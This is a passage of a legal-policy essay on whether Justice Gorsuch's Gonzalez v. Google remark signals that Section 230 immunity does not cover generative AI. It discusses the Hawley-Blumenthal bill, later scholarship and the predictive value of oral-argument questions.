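In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), mentions neither Gorsuch nor *Gonzalez*. The senators justified the bill by pointing to deepfakes and what they considered Congress's mistakes with social media. The Examiner's reporter, not the senators, connected the bill to Gorsuch's remark.

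The bill is poor evidence of what the existing law means. The announcement used the word "clarify," which implies that Section 230 already excludes generative AI, but also promised a clause that "strips" AI companies of immunity, which implies that they have some. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), thought Hawley acted because he expected courts to stretch the statute as far as they could.

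The bill also went further than Gorsuch's distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have removed immunity from any claim involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI, so it might have reached services that used the technology on material their users had written. In December, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, announced that an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent had failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

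### Who still cites it

Later writers often leave Gorsuch out. Beatrice Nolan's October 2025 article for Fortune is about whether Section 230 covers chatbots, and most of her experts think it doesn't. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, distinguished AI that extracts quotations and snippets, for which immunity often survives, from chatbots that "generate new, organic outputs." That is nearly Gorsuch's distinction, but neither she nor Nolan mentioned him, and neither did Brown. Cistulli (2026) opened the law review comment *Generative AI Meets Section 230* by calling the question "novel," which suggests that the remark had not gone far toward answering it.

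Gilchrist's *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States*, a 2025 comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online*, cites the transcript page containing the remark as a sign of the Court's confusion. Gilchrist notes how widely the justices' questions ranged, from AI-generated content to whether a bank would be liable for letting Osama bin Laden open an account, but does not attribute the remark to Gorsuch. He disagrees with the remark's view of the law, arguing that the Court should have affirmed a broad reading of Section 230 and that this would probably have protected chatbots as well.

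Huddleston's *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* discusses both *Gonzalez* and generative AI without citing the remark. She regards a language model's answer as effectively a recommendation, and concludes that if recommendation algorithms lose their immunity, AI products are unlikely to get it. Gorsuch's point depended on distinguishing recommendations from generated answers. On his reasoning, a platform could win on recommendations and still be liable for what its chatbot wrote. Huddleston also writes that Cox and Wyden have not clearly stated their view of generative AI, although the headline of the Marketplace interview she cites states it.

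### Whether it is a signal

At the argument, Gorsuch raised the point with the lawyers for the family, the federal government and Google, so it was more than a passing thought. People also tend to assume for the sake of argument what they expect listeners to accept, and he evidently thought generative AI was the easy case and recommendations the hard one. Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, accepted the general principle that a company can be responsible for content it creates. She conceded very little, because the statute already provides for that, and it remained unresolved whether a chatbot's answer is the company's content.

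All this is evidence about one justice, and a majority takes five. The others showed little interest in new rules. Justice Elena Kagan joked that they were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet," and she and Justice Brett Kavanaugh both suggested that changing the law might be a job for Congress. Fung and Sneed (2023), in *Supreme Court hears Gonzalez v. Google case against Big Tech*, reported for CNN that the justices were worried about a wave of lawsuits. The justices were thinking of lawsuits over recommendations, but one with that worry might also hesitate to expose every chatbot to suit.

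Before the ruling, Oremus and Lima wrote that if the Court firmly protected YouTube's recommendations, that could favor a broad reading of Section 230 that also covered chatbots, while a decision limiting the law might be a sign that Gorsuch was right. The Court did neither, so no justice had to vote on his premise.

Political scientists and legal scholars have found that questions at oral argument help to predict votes. In a statistical study, *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court from the Pattern of Questioning at Oral Argument* (2010), Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that the side that gets more questions is more likely to lose. But their method uses the volume of questioning across many cases to predict which party will win. It cannot show whether a justice believes something he has asked a lawyer to assume, especially about a technology that neither party's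 case involved.
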